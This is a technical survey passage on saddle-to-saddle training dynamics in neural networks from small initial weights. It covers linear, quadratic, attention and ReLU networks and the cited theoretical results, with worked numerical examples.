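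Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent, started at random in a cube, takes a number of steps exponential in d. A single strict saddle causes this only from a very contrived start. On their two-variable example x₁² − x₂², a step size of ¼ multiplies x₂ by 1.5 at each step, so a start at x₂ = 0.01 reaches 1 in 12 steps. The exponential time comes from passing d saddles in a row. While one coordinate escapes, the flow pulls the next one towards zero, so each escape starts from a smaller value than the one before and takes longer. If every saddle took twice as long as the previous one, the twentieth would take about half a million times as long as the first.

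The plateau at zero has a different cause and needs only one saddle. When r is three or more, the plateau's length is a power of 1/ε because the descent directions near that saddle have no curvature. Du and colleagues also discuss a remedy, perturbed gradient descent, which adds a small random displacement whenever the gradient becomes small and needs only polynomially many steps on their function. But the general guarantee behind it is only to find a point where the gradient is nearly zero and no Hessian eigenvalue is strongly negative. When three or more layers start small, the saddle at zero is such a point, so an algorithm could satisfy the guarantee without leaving the plateau.

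### Lazy and feature-learning training

So far the weights have been small enough for training to begin near the saddle. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied larger scales in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, using a linear model. Each coefficient is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², and both pᵢ and qᵢ start at α. The output therefore starts at zero for every α, but the slopes with respect to pᵢ and qᵢ are proportional to α. When α is large, the initial gradient is steep and training starts far from any saddle.

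Gradient flow keeps the product pᵢqᵢ at α². Suppose a coefficient has to reach 1. If α = 10, p rises to 10.025 and q falls to 9.975, so each changes by 0.25%. This is the lazy regime, where the model behaves like linear regression on fixed features. If α = 0.01, p has to grow a hundredfold while q falls almost to zero. This is the feature-learning regime, which Woodworth and colleagues call the rich regime.

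The two regimes can reach different solutions even when both fit the training data perfectly. With fewer examples than inputs, many coefficient vectors fit, and Woodworth and colleagues derive exactly which one the flow reaches for each α. As α grows, this solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As α shrinks, it approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few nonzero coefficients. For example, if the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 2, any β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits. Their formula gives (0.80, 0.39) for α = 1, (0.95, 0.10) for α = 0.1 and (0.995, 0.010) for α = 0.01. The limits are (0.8, 0.4) for large α and (1, 0) for small α.

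The second coefficient shrinks because the first grows twice as fast during the escape, so this is the ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) law in another setting. As before, when the growth rates are close, the initial scale must be very small to keep the second coefficient small. With inputs (1, 0.9) and target 1, reducing the second coefficient to about 0.01 would require an α near 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that α may have to shrink exponentially in 1/δ to bring the sum of absolute values within a fraction δ of its minimum. They suggest that this is why the small-α limit has been hard to reach in matrix factorisation experiments.

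Depth removes much of this difficulty. Woodworth and colleagues show that if pᵢ³ − qᵢ³ or a higher power replaces the difference of squares, α needs to shrink only polynomially. This is because, with three factors, a weight obeys dw/dt = s·w², so 1/w = 1/ε − st and the weight reaches order one in a sudden burst. If a second weight grows at 90% of the first weight's rate, it is only about 10ε when the first bursts. With two factors it would be about ε^0.1, or 0.5 for ε = 0.001. Depth therefore makes the selection much sharper, but escape takes time of order 1/ε.

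Whether feature learning gives better predictions depends on the target. Woodworth and colleagues studied sparse targets, which use only k of d random inputs. With small α, on the order of k·log d examples are enough, while the lazy solution needs on the order of d. Close to the minimum number of examples, α has to be extremely small, but with slightly more data a much larger α works. Since small weights slow the escape, they recommend the largest scale that still generalises. If the target were spread evenly over all the inputs, small α would not reduce the number of examples needed.

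*Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* gives a more favourable trade-off for reconstructing a low-rank matrix from measurements. The model is UUᵀ, where U can have many more columns than the true rank requires. Training first turns the columns of U towards the right subspace, then enlarges them as U leaves the saddle, and finally refines the fit. The number of steps grows with log(1/α), where α is the initial scale, while the bound on the final error shrinks as α^(21/16). Making α ten times smaller therefore improves the bound about twentyfold and adds only a fixed number of steps. The theorem assumes that the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, which ensures a clear gap between the true directions and the spurious ones.

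Even so, the theorem requires extremely small starting weights when the true matrix has both strong and weak directions. Let κ now be the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero singular values of the true matrix's factor X. Even when U has as many columns as rows, the bound on α contains the factor (2κ²)^(−6κ²), which is 1/64 for κ = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻²² for κ = 2. The bound is a sufficient condition, and much larger weights probably work in practice. Extra columns also help a little, because a wider random U starts closer to the right subspace and takes less time to align.

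### What counts as small in a wide network

A weight size that counts as small in a narrow network can count as large in a wide one, because the effects of many units add up. Jacot and colleagues drew the weights of deep linear networks with variance w^(−γ), where w is now the width of the hidden layers, and let w grow. They measured the distances in weight space from the starting point to the nearest saddle and to the nearest global minimum.

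If a network of width w starts from random weights with variance w^(−γ) and γ is above 1, its distance to the nearest saddle shrinks as w^(−(γ−1)/2), while its distance to the nearest minimum stays of order one. If γ is below 1, the network starts very close to a minimum and far from every saddle. At γ = 1, both distances are of order one. The change happens at γ = 1 because a random w × w matrix whose entries have variance w^(−γ) stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 2w^((1−γ)/2). When γ is above 1, this factor shrinks as w grows, so each hidden layer weakens the signal more in wider networks.

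Below γ = 1, a wide network trains in the lazy regime. This range includes the scaling used in the original neural tangent kernel theory, γ = 1 − 1/L. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer linear networks of widths 10, 100 and 1,000. In the lazy regime, the plateaus disappeared as width increased. At γ = 1 they stayed roughly the same length from width 100 to 1,000, and above γ = 1 they grew longer.

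The regimes also differed in what the networks learned. In another experiment, networks had to fill in a 30 × 30 rank-one matrix from 20% of its entries. Networks in the lazy regime ended with matrices of almost full rank, and their errors on the missing entries were at least about as large as those from predicting zero everywhere. With small initial weights, the error approached zero. The theory of the escape takes ε to zero at a fixed width, so Jacot and colleagues only conjecture that every γ above 1 behaves this way.

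Woodworth and colleagues found the same transition in a different way. In a two-layer factorisation with k hidden units and weights of standard deviation α, the units' contributions to the output have random signs and partly cancel, so the initial output is about α²√k. The squared weights don't cancel, so they add up to about α²k. Woodworth and colleagues prove for a special class of measurements that α²k determines the regime, and their matrix-completion experiments suggest that this holds more widely. Setting α² = k^(−γ) gives α²k = k^(1−γ), so the behaviour again changes at γ = 1. The initial output alone is a poor guide to the regime, because it can be small when α²k is large. With 10,000 units and α = 0.05, the initial output is only about 0.25, but α²k is 25.

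### Layers that start at different scales

A single number for the initial scale also doesn't capture differences between layers. Zhang et al. cite Kunin et al. (2024) and Tu et al. (2024) for the observation that changing the initial weights can turn a staged loss curve into a smooth exponential one. They cite Dominé et al. (2025) for the view that the relative scale of the layers sets the strength of feature learning. Even the two-weight network shows how this can happen.

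Let A = ab be the amplitude of a mode with singular value s, and let D = a² − b² be the conserved imbalance between the layers. Since (a² + b²)² = D² + 4A², the gradient flow for whitened inputs becomes

dA/dt = √(D² + 4A²)·(s − A).

When D = 0, this is the logistic equation, which has the plateau. If |D| is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant, and A approaches s exponentially from the start. For s = 1 and a = 0.001, the network learns half of the mode by time 6.9 if b starts at 0.001, by time 3.0 if b starts at 0.1, and by time 0.6 if b starts at 1. Raising the scale of one layer is enough to remove the plateau, which is the r = 1 case of the escape law.

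By the same equation, one network can train in both regimes at once. Suppose two modes both start with a = 1 and b close to zero, and have singular values of 100 and 0.01. As the network learns them, a grows about tenfold in the strong mode and stays almost exactly at 1 in the weak mode. Training is therefore feature-learning for the incoming weights of the strong mode and lazy for those of the weak one.

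Which layer starts small matters too. If the incoming weights are large and the outgoing ones small, the outgoing weights can fit the target using hidden features that hardly change. If the incoming weights are small and the outgoing ones large, the incoming weights soon turn towards the signal. In a linear network, this turning has little effect on how the function evolves, because the neural tangent kernel depends mainly on the large outgoing weights, which barely move. With ReLU units, this turning changes which inputs each unit responds to. *Get rich quick*, by Kunin and colleagues, likewise concludes that unbalanced initialisation can promote rapid feature learning.

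### Large weights that still learn in stages

Staged learning can occur without small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues started two-layer linear networks from large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first, with no opening plateau, then levelled off and dropped in the usual S-shaped steps.

This happens because gradient flow preserves certain relations between hidden units. If the weights of every unit, incoming and outgoing together, are multiples of one common vector, they remain so throughout training, and the network can represent only what a single hidden unit could. It quickly learns the best such function and then stops near a saddle, where it has not yet learned the next mode. The perturbation contains a small component along that mode, which must grow exponentially before the loss can fall again. The length of this later plateau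 therefore depends on the size of the perturbation, however large the other weights are.

If the initial rank equals the number of modes the network needs, there are no later plateaus either. The loss falls exponentially, as it does in the lazy regime, but the network still ends with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning. A smooth exponential loss curve therefore doesn't prove that training is lazy.

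Zhang and colleagues also increased the scale of random, full-rank initial weights. The plateaus gradually shortened, and at intermediate scales the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing rank, though they didn't come as close to the saddles. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, in networks capable of staged learning, the strength of feature learning depends on how far the initial weights are from a configuration equivalent to a network with only a few hidden units. Starting near zero is one way to keep that distance small, because a network whose weights are all zero is equivalent to one with no hidden units.

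## What changes when the hidden units are quadratic?

A quadratic unit squares the weighted sum of its inputs. How a network of these units leaves the saddle depends on whether training also changes their outgoing weights. If those weights stay fixed, the escape resembles that of a two-layer linear network, where directions grow exponentially at different rates. If training changes them too, growth is slow at first and then explosive, and one unit grows much larger than the others even when no direction has an advantage.

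### Fixed outgoing weights: growth by direction

Let every outgoing weight equal one. The network is then f(x) = ‖Wx‖² = Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)², where wᵢ is row i of W and holds the incoming weights of unit i. Expanding the squared error gives

L = ½⟨y²⟩ − Σᵢ wᵢᵀAwᵢ + ½⟨‖Wx‖⁴⟩, with A = ⟨y·xxᵀ⟩.

The matrix A averages the target times the products of pairs of inputs, and it takes over the role of C. Near zero the last term is negligible, so the gradient flow is

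dwᵢ/dt = 2Awᵢ.

The component of wᵢ along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ therefore changes as e^(2λt). As in linear networks, but with eigenvalues in place of singular values, the component along the second eigenvector is of order ε^(1 − λ₂/λ₁) when the component along the top one reaches order one. Every unit obeys the same equation, so the ratio between two units' components along a given eigenvector stays constant.

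Unlike singular values, eigenvalues can be negative, but this network can only produce outputs of zero or more. So it can't use a direction with a negative eigenvalue, and weights along that direction shrink. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, the origin is a strict saddle. If they are all negative, the origin is a local minimum and small weights never escape. If they are all positive, the origin is a local maximum, which gradient descent leaves as it leaves a saddle.

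Suppose the target is x₁² and the two inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Then A is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so the weights on x₂ grow at a third of the rate of those on x₁, even though the target doesn't depend on x₂. They grow because any squared input raises the network's average output, which starts too low. Most theoretical work removes this effect by subtracting each unit's average output, ‖wᵢ‖². The diagonal entries of A then become 2 and 0, and only the weights on x₁ grow.

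With this subtraction, the whole course of training has a simple form for Gaussian inputs. Let the target be xᵀZx minus its average, where Z is a symmetric matrix. The loss is then the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − Z, and after a rescaling of time the gradient flow is

dW/dt = W(Z − WᵀW).

This is the Oja flow, which Erkki Oja introduced in 1982 as a model of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Martin and colleagues used the same flow in their work on silent alignment in linear networks. If the eigenvectors of M = WᵀW start aligned with those of Z, each eigenvalue m of M obeys dm/dt = 2m(z − m), where z is the matching eigenvalue of Z. The same logistic equation governs a mode of a linear network.

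The flow also has an exact solution for any start W₀:

M(t) = e^(tZ)W₀ᵀ [I + 2W₀(∫₀ᵗ e^(2sZ) ds)W₀ᵀ]⁻¹ W₀e^(tZ).

While the weights are small, the bracket is close to the identity I and M grows freely. Later the bracket grows too and stops each direction at its final size. If the weights start random and the eigenvalues of Z are all different, a network with m units learns the m largest positive eigenvalues of Z. For example, if Z has eigenvalues 3, 1 and −2, one unit learns the 3, two units learn the 3 and the 1, and adding more units never lets the network learn the −2.

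*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely this picture applies by considering any smooth layer of interchangeable units in which a unit's gradient vanishes when its own weights are zero. If each column of W now holds all the weights of one unit, the output near zero is a constant plus tr(WWᵀA(x)), up to third-order terms. The architecture affects this expression only through the matrix A(x). Two-layer linear networks, tanh networks and quadratic units with fixed outgoing weights all have this form. When the matrices A(x) share their eigenvectors and meet some further conditions, mode k switches on at a time of about log(1/ε)/ζₖ, where ζₖ is its growth rate.

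Ziyin and colleagues compared several small networks with their quadratic approximations, using gradient descent, momentum and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The approximation followed the original network almost exactly when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, but visibly departed from it at 0.2.

### Trained outgoing weights: growth by unit

Now let f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ(uᵢ·x)², and train both the outgoing weights vᵢ and the incoming weights uᵢ. The leading term in the loss is −Σᵢ vᵢuᵢᵀAuᵢ, which is cubic, so the origin is a degenerate saddle. Near it, each unit obeys

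dv/dt = uᵀAu, du/dt = 2vAu.

With one input, A is a number a, and the equations become dv/dt = au² and du/dt = 2avu. The difference u² − 2v² stays constant. If it starts at zero, then u² = 2v² throughout and dv/dt = 2av². Measuring time in units of 1/(2a) leaves the same equation as for three small scalar layers,

dv/dt = v², whose solution is 1/v(t) = 1/v(0) − t.

A larger weight grows at a higher relative rate, which Zhang and colleagues call a rich-get-richer process. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.008, their values of 1/v start at 100 and 125, and both fall by one per unit of time. At time 99 these values are 1 and 26, so the larger unit has reached 1 while the smaller one is at about 0.04. Under exponential growth, the smaller unit would be at 0.8 when the larger one reached 1. The table compares these two growth laws with cubic growth, using the same starting values.

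| Growth law | Time for the larger unit to reach 1 | Smaller unit at that time |
|---|---|---|
| dv/dt = v | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| dv/dt = v² | 99 | 0.038 |
| dv/dt = v³ | 5,000 | 0.013 |

The last row describes units that cube their weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the separation between units is at least as strong for higher powers, and their simulations of cubic units are consistent with this. They also simulated the activation z·tanh(z), which behaves like z² for small z, and again found that units grew one at a time.

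Their formal result covers many inputs. They assume that A has both positive and negative eigenvalues and that every weight starts as an independent Gaussian draw with small standard deviation ε. When the weights of one unit reach order one, the weights of all the others are almost surely still of order ε. By contrast, in a linear network with a clear top mode, all the units grow together along the same direction.

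The derivation first reduces each unit to a single equation, which is possible because growth along one eigenvector determines growth along the others. If the component along the leading eigenvector grows by a factor g, the component with eigenvalue λₖ grows by g^(λₖ/λ₁). The leading eigenvector has the largest positive eigenvalue if v is positive and the most negative one if v is negative. Solving the equation gives a finite time, of order 1/ε, at which the unit's weights would become infinite if the cubic term acted alone. These times differ between units by amounts also of order 1/ε, so when the first unit's weights reach order one, the other units are still far from those times and have grown only by a constant factor.

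Within the leading unit, directions with larger eigenvalues still grow faster. When the unit reaches order one, g is about 1/ε, so the unit's component along eigenvector k is about ε^(1 − λₖ/λ₁), as in the linear case. If the top eigenvalues are tied, the unit keeps its initial mixture of those directions.

Zhang and colleagues used the target y = x₁² + x₂² with standard Gaussian inputs. Without subtracting averages, A is four times the identity, so no direction has an advantage. Both eigenvalues are positive, so the assumption of the formal result doesn't hold here. They trained ten units with trainable outgoing weights, starting from ε = 0.005. One unit grew first while the other nine stayed near zero, and a second grew after another plateau. The best fit with one unit is 4/3 times the square of the input's projection onto a single direction, which lowers the loss from 4 to 1.33. The loss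 stays there until the second unit grows. If the outgoing weights had been fixed at one, both directions would have grown at the same rate, and the loss would have fallen to zero without a long second plateau.

### Width and equal eigenvalues

Width affects the plateaus differently under the two mechanisms. In a linear network, extra hidden units hardly change the plateaus once there are enough units to learn every direction. When units compete, the length of a plateau depends on the gaps between their starting values. Adding units means more random draws, which puts the largest starting values closer together and makes the largest one larger.

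We can estimate the effect of width from dv/dt = v², with starting values drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.01. With 10 units, the two largest values average about 0.0154 and 0.0100. Starting from these averages, the first unit reaches 1 at time 64, and the second would need another 35 units of time if nothing else changed. With 100 units, the averages are about 0.0251 and 0.0215, and these times fall to 39 and 7. In the real network, the first unit has already fitted part of the target, so the second grows under a reduced error, but the delay between them still shrinks as width increases.

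Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction with linear self-attention. Attention is the part of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, that combines information from different positions in a sequence. In each attention head, the query and key weights determine how strongly one position draws on another, and the value weights determine what passes between them. Linear attention omits the softmax function that standard attention uses to normalise these strengths. Each linear head corresponds to a hidden unit, and its output is a product of value, key and query weights, so it has three trainable factors, like v(u·x)².

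The task was linear regression within a sequence. Each sequence contained input-output pairs generated with its own coefficients, and the model had to predict the output for one more input. Adding heads shortened the plateaus, while adding hidden units to a linear network had little effect on its loss curve. This supports the theory well, because the two models responded differently to the same change. Extra heads can therefore speed up learning without letting the model represent anything new.

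Zhang and colleagues also ran their experiment on linear attention, this time making three positive eigenvalues of A more equal instead of the singular values of C. The plateaus again became shorter. But when all three eigenvalues were equal, linear attention kept its later plateaus, while the linear network had lost them. The heads still started at different sizes, which was enough to make them learn at different times. This explains the earlier puzzle of why linear attention learned in stages even when the eigenvalues that supposedly set the plateau lengths were equal.

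Small changes to a model can move it from one mechanism to the other. If a single matrix replaces the product of key and query weights, a linear attention head has only two trainable factors. One head can then represent the whole solution, so there are no later saddles. Softmax has a similar effect in the attention layer that Ziyin and colleagues analyse, which has trainable value and readout weights. When the query and key weights are near zero, softmax attention averages over positions. Its leading term contains only the value and readout weights, and the query and key weights first appear at fourth order. The optimiser also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that linear attention learns all its heads at the same time under an idealised version of Muon, which equalises the singular values of each weight update.

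A cubic leading term alone doesn't make units compete. A three-layer linear network has one too, but its hidden units share first-layer weights, and the network still adds one direction at a time. In linear attention, by contrast, all three factors belong to the same head. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this distinction predicts how each layer of a deeper network behaves. Directions would separate if a unit's activation is linear in its own incoming weights, and units would separate if it is quadratic. Their simulations of deeper networks fit this rule, but the formal analysis covers only two layers.

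### Many directions at once

The detailed results for high-dimensional inputs mostly concern networks with fixed outgoing weights, where the Oja flow and its exact solution are available. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, study a target of the form

y = (1/‖Λ‖) Σⱼ λⱼ((θⱼ·x)² − 1), with λⱼ = j^(−p).

The inputs are d independent standard Gaussians. The r unknown directions θⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors, and r grows as d raised to a power below one. The factor ‖Λ‖, the square root of the sum of the λⱼ², keeps the size of y constant. The trained network has k quadratic units with their averages subtracted, and its output is scaled by a fixed factor of 1/√k.

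Each unit's weight vector starts with a length of about one, but because its direction is random in d dimensions, its overlap with any given θⱼ is only about 1/√d. This overlap plays the role of ε, since it has to grow exponentially before the network can learn the direction.

Under gradient flow on the whole data distribution, the network learns direction j at time

Tⱼ = √k · ‖Λ‖ · log(d/k) / λⱼ.

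The network has learned direction θⱼ when θⱼ lies almost entirely in the span of the hidden units' weight vectors. In the limit of large d, this alignment jumps from zero to one at time Tⱼ, for nearly as many directions as there are hidden units. The network learns direction j at time 1/λⱼ = j^p, measured in multiples of √k·‖Λ‖·log(d/k), so when p = 1 the tenth direction takes ten times as long as the first.

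Adding up the jumps gives the loss curve. By rescaled time t, the network has learned the directions up to j = t^(1/p). If p is above ½, the remaining loss is the sum of j^(−2p) over the later directions, which is proportional to t^(−(2p−1)/p). The limited width adds a second term, so the loss behaves as

t^(−(2p−1)/p) + k^(−(2p−1)).

For p = 1 this is 1/t + 1/k. Many sharp transitions therefore add up to a smooth power law, which researchers call a scaling law in large models. If p is below ½, the weak directions together hold most of the signal. The network then needs a number of units proportional to r, and training takes time of order r·log d.

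The proof is difficult because random starting weights couple all the directions. Ben Arous and colleagues use the fact that the equation for the alignments preserves order, meaning that a larger starting matrix gives a larger matrix at every later time. They can therefore bound the true trajectory between two simpler ones in which the directions evolve separately.

They prove the same scaling for a version of stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, keeps the weight vectors perpendicular and of unit length, and fits their sizes in a final step. For p above ½, this method needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about d² in the lazy regime. For p below ½, the bound is about d·r^(1+p), though they conjecture that d·r is enough. When r = 1, the task is phase retrieval, which means recovering one direction from squared measurements, and its thresholds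 depend on sampling noise.

Ziyin and colleagues derive the same exponent in a different way. Their formula gives t^(−(2p−1)/p) if the growth rates fall as j^(−p) and the contributions to the loss fall as j^(−2p). They confirmed the predicted power law in a tanh network built on fixed wave-like features of the input, but an ordinary network trained on the raw input did not follow it. The power law therefore depends on structure in the features as well as on growth from small weights.

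### Finite data and very wide networks

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) let the width grow in proportion to the input dimension d and the number of examples n grow in proportion to d². The target is again a quadratic function with matrix Z, but Z now has no negative eigenvalues and its rank is proportional to d. Their analysis replaces the matrices xxᵀ − I with symmetric Gaussian matrices of the same mean and covariance. They conjecture that this replacement makes no difference in the limit, and simulations with 150 inputs gave nearly the same training curves for both kinds of matrix.

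With unlimited data, the network follows the Oja flow towards Z. With finite data and weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, the late part of training follows an Oja flow towards a noisy version of Z:

dW/dt = 2ρW(Z + √ξ·G − WᵀW) − 2μW.

The network ends with the largest positive eigenvalues of Z + √ξ·G − (μ/ρ)I, up to one per unit. Here G is a random symmetric Gaussian matrix, μ is the strength of the weight decay, and ρ is a factor that slows training. The amount of noise is ξ = (d²/2n)(E + Δ/2), where E is the final squared error in the learned matrix, per input dimension, and Δ is the variance of the noise in the targets. More examples reduce ξ directly and also by reducing E. A shortage of data therefore changes the matrix whose eigenvalues determine which directions survive.

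This result relies on methods from statistical physics and on the assumption that early training eventually stops affecting the network. The predictions agreed closely with gradient descent at d = 100. Above a certain width, which can be well below d, extra units no longer change the final function. In the limit of large d, the squared error relative to the final function shrinks as 1/t³ for networks above this width and as 1/t for narrower ones. The 1/t rate matches that of linear networks with too few hidden units.

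This study starts from weights large enough for WᵀW to have eigenvalues of order one, so it does not explain how training escapes from zero. Without weight decay, the final error depended strongly on the initial scale when examples were scarce, but this dependence disappeared once n/d² passed a threshold set by the widths and the target noise. Based on simulations without target noise, Martin and colleagues also conjecture how many examples exact recovery needs. For a target of rank 0.3d, their conjecture gives about 0.255d² examples for a network with 0.3d units. The number rises to about 0.378d² at 0.65d units and then stays constant.

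*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) studies the best solution on a finite training set instead of the path towards it. Its equations agree with those of Martin and colleagues where the two settings overlap. When the target's eigenvalues fall as j^(−p), the training targets are noisy and weight decay is weak, the test error of a narrow network falls with width k as k^(−(2p−1)). Ben Arous and colleagues found the same width term. Once k passes about (n/d)^(1/(2p)), the error starts to rise as kd/n, because the additional directions mostly fit noise.

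There is no comparable theory for networks whose outgoing weights are also trained. Martin and colleagues derive the high-dimensional equations for this case but leave analyzing them to later work.

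## How do ReLU networks leave the saddle?

The Hessian argument fails for a ReLU unit because the unit has a kink at zero. A simple example is a single unit with a positive input, f(x) = a·max(0, wx), with x scaled and c defined as in the smallest linear network. When a and w are near zero, the squared error is a constant minus c·aw if w is positive, and exactly constant if w is negative. The mixed second derivative is therefore −c for positive w and zero for negative w, so no single Hessian describes both sides.

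The leading term still scales with the square of the weights, whichever side of the kink w is on. This property, called homogeneity, extends to deeper networks and is enough to work out how the weights leave the saddle. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output by 10^L.

### Direction settles while the weights are still small

Let θ be the vector of all the weights, and write the loss near zero as a constant minus F(θ). For squared error, F(θ) is the average over the data of target times output, and F(kθ) = k^L·F(θ) for any positive k. Split θ into its length r and its direction u, which is a point on the unit sphere. The gradient flow becomes

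dr/dt = L·r^(L−1)·F(u),  du/dt = r^(L−2)·∇ₛF(u),

where ∇ₛF is the gradient of F along the sphere. The direction climbs F on the sphere, and the length grows wherever F is positive.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) uses this split to show that the direction can settle while the weights are still too small to change the loss much. The relative growth rate of r is L·r^(L−2)·F(u), which contains the same factor r^(L−2) as the equation for u, so this factor affects how fast the weights move along their path but not the path itself. If the length grows fiftyfold while the direction settles, it grows fiftyfold from any small starting length. Weights that start with length 10⁻⁶ then have length 5 × 10⁻⁵ when their direction has settled, and the loss has hardly changed.

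With two layers, the direction settles in a time that doesn't depend on ε, as in silent alignment. With three or more small layers, this time grows as the same power of 1/ε as the escape time, but the weights are still of order ε when the direction settles.

### Units collect in a few directions

In a two-layer network with one output, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x), F is a sum with one term aⱼG(wⱼ) for each hidden unit. Here

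G(w) = ⟨y·max(0, w·x)⟩

measures how well a unit with incoming weights w correlates with the targets. Near the saddle, each unit therefore moves independently of the others:

da/dt = G(w),  dw/dt = a·D(w).

The vector D(w) is the average of target times input over all inputs, where inputs that leave the unit inactive count as zero. The unit is active when w·x is positive.

As in linear networks, a² − |w|² stays constant. Suppose that |a| = |w| at the start, so that a never changes sign. If a is positive, the direction v = w/|w| and the length of w obey

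dv/dt = D(v) − G(v)·v,  d(log|w|)/dt = G(v).

If a is negative, both right-hand sides change sign. Units with positive outgoing weights therefore rotate to increase G, and units with negative ones rotate to decrease it. They settle at maxima and minima of G, where w is parallel to D(w), and then grow at the rate |G|. In a linear network with one output, D is the same vector C for every unit, so all units align with the same line. In a ReLU network, D depends on which inputs activate the unit, so G can have several maxima and minima.

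Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly discovered this early alignment in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018). They divided the space of incoming weights into sectors, one for each pattern of active and inactive inputs. Each sector has its own D and contains at most one resting direction. The number of sectors depends only on the training inputs, so as ε goes to zero, gradient flow can produce only finitely many functions, however many hidden units the network has. In one experiment, they trained a network with 200 hidden units on five points with targets 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. From small weights, the network usually joined the points with straight lines, while larger starting weights gave an irregular curve.

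### Two points worked by hand

In this example, the input p = (2, 1) has target 1 and the input q = (−0.5, 1) has target −1. The second coordinate is always 1 and acts as a bias. The two inputs are perpendicular, and p is twice as long as q. The table shows what happens to a unit in each sector. We measure the angle of w anticlockwise from (1, 0).

| Active inputs | Angle of w | D(w) | Units with a > 0 | Units with a < 0 |
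|---|---|---|---|---|
| p only | −63° to 27° | (1, 0.5) | turn to p | turn away until inactive |
| p and q | 27° to 117° | (1.25, 0) | turn to p | turn to q |
| q only | 117° to 207° | (0.25, −0.5) | turn away until inactive | turn to q |
| neither | 207° to 297° | (0, 0) | never move | never move |

A unit with positive a at 80° is active on both inputs, so it turns towards (1.25, 0), at 0°. At 27° it becomes inactive on q, and D becomes (1, 0.5), which points exactly along p, so the unit stays there. If the starting directions are spread evenly, half of the units with positive a end up pointing along p, and half of those with negative a end up pointing along q. The rest become inactive on both inputs and no longer contribute.

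The value of G is 1.12 along p and −0.56 along q, so the units along p grow twice as fast. When the units along p reach order one, those along q are only of order √ε. This is the same ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) law, with the two values of |G| in place of the singular values. The units along p then fit the target at p without affecting the output at q, which halves the loss. The network stays near a second saddle until the units along q have grown too.

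Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, trained 60 hidden units on these two points. The network left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000, close to the predicted ratio of two. They also proved that, for any number of mutually perpendicular inputs, one group of units fits all the positive targets, the network pauses near a saddle, and then another group fits all the negative targets. The loss goes to zero, and as ε shrinks, the sum of the squared final weights approaches the smallest value possible for a network that fits the data.

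The proof assumes that the inputs are perpendicular, or very nearly so, because otherwise the units keep turning as they grow. It also assumes that the network starts with a positive-output unit that is active on every input with a positive target, and a negative-output unit that is active on every input with a negative target. With random starting weights, the width needed to meet this second assumption grows exponentially with the number of examples.

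### From heuristic to theorem

Maennel and colleagues' argument for early alignment was partly informal. *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) gives a rigorous proof for every network whose output scales with the square of its weights, including deep ReLU networks in which only two layers are trained. If the starting weights are small enough, either their direction comes close to one where F is stationary on the sphere, or the weights shrink much closer to zero.

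The kink also means that gradient flow may not have a unique solution. For the function u₁|u₂|, a flow that climbs from the point (1, 0) can stay there for any length of time before leaving, so no fixed time is long enough to guarantee alignment. Kumar and Haupt's theorem therefore assumes a starting point from which the flow has only one solution. Almost every point meets this condition in the example, but they could not prove the same for ReLU networks in general.

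*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) showed how small the starting weights must be in two-layer networks. If each weight starts at about ε/√m, where m is the number of hidden units, the required ε depends on the data but not on m, so the result also holds for infinitely wide networks. The main theorem assumes that G has no saddle points on the sphere, because a unit can stay near such a point for an arbitrarily long time. This assumption always holds for two-dimensional inputs. The theorem also leaves out a small fraction of units that start almost exactly opposite the direction they should turn toward.

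### Data that no straight line separates

Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have target 1, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) have target −1. No straight line separates the two classes, a pattern known as XOR. The average of target times input is zero, so the quadratic leading term disappears for a linear or tanh network. A ReLU network still has one. Since max(0, w₁) + max(0, −w₁) = |w₁|, we get

G(w) = ¼(|w₁| − |w₂|).

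G has maxima at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). All four have |G| = ¼, so four groups of units grow at the same exponential rate. The kink therefore gives the network a first-order signal that smooth units don't have.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved a general version for classification with logistic loss. Units grow at rate |G|, so those that settle where |G| is largest outgrow the others. When these leading units reach a small size r, the rest are smaller by a further power of r. The leading units also keep their directions until they reach a size that doesn't depend on ε. Until then, the network behaves like one with a single unit for each of these directions, regardless of its width.

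On XOR data, a random unit is equally likely to end up in each of the four directions, so m units cover all four with probability at least 1 − 4·(¾)^m, or about 99% for 20 units. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained 4,096 ReLU units on clusters of points in this pattern, and almost all the units ended up in the four predicted directions. The same happened when they skewed the pattern so the clusters were no longer at right angles.

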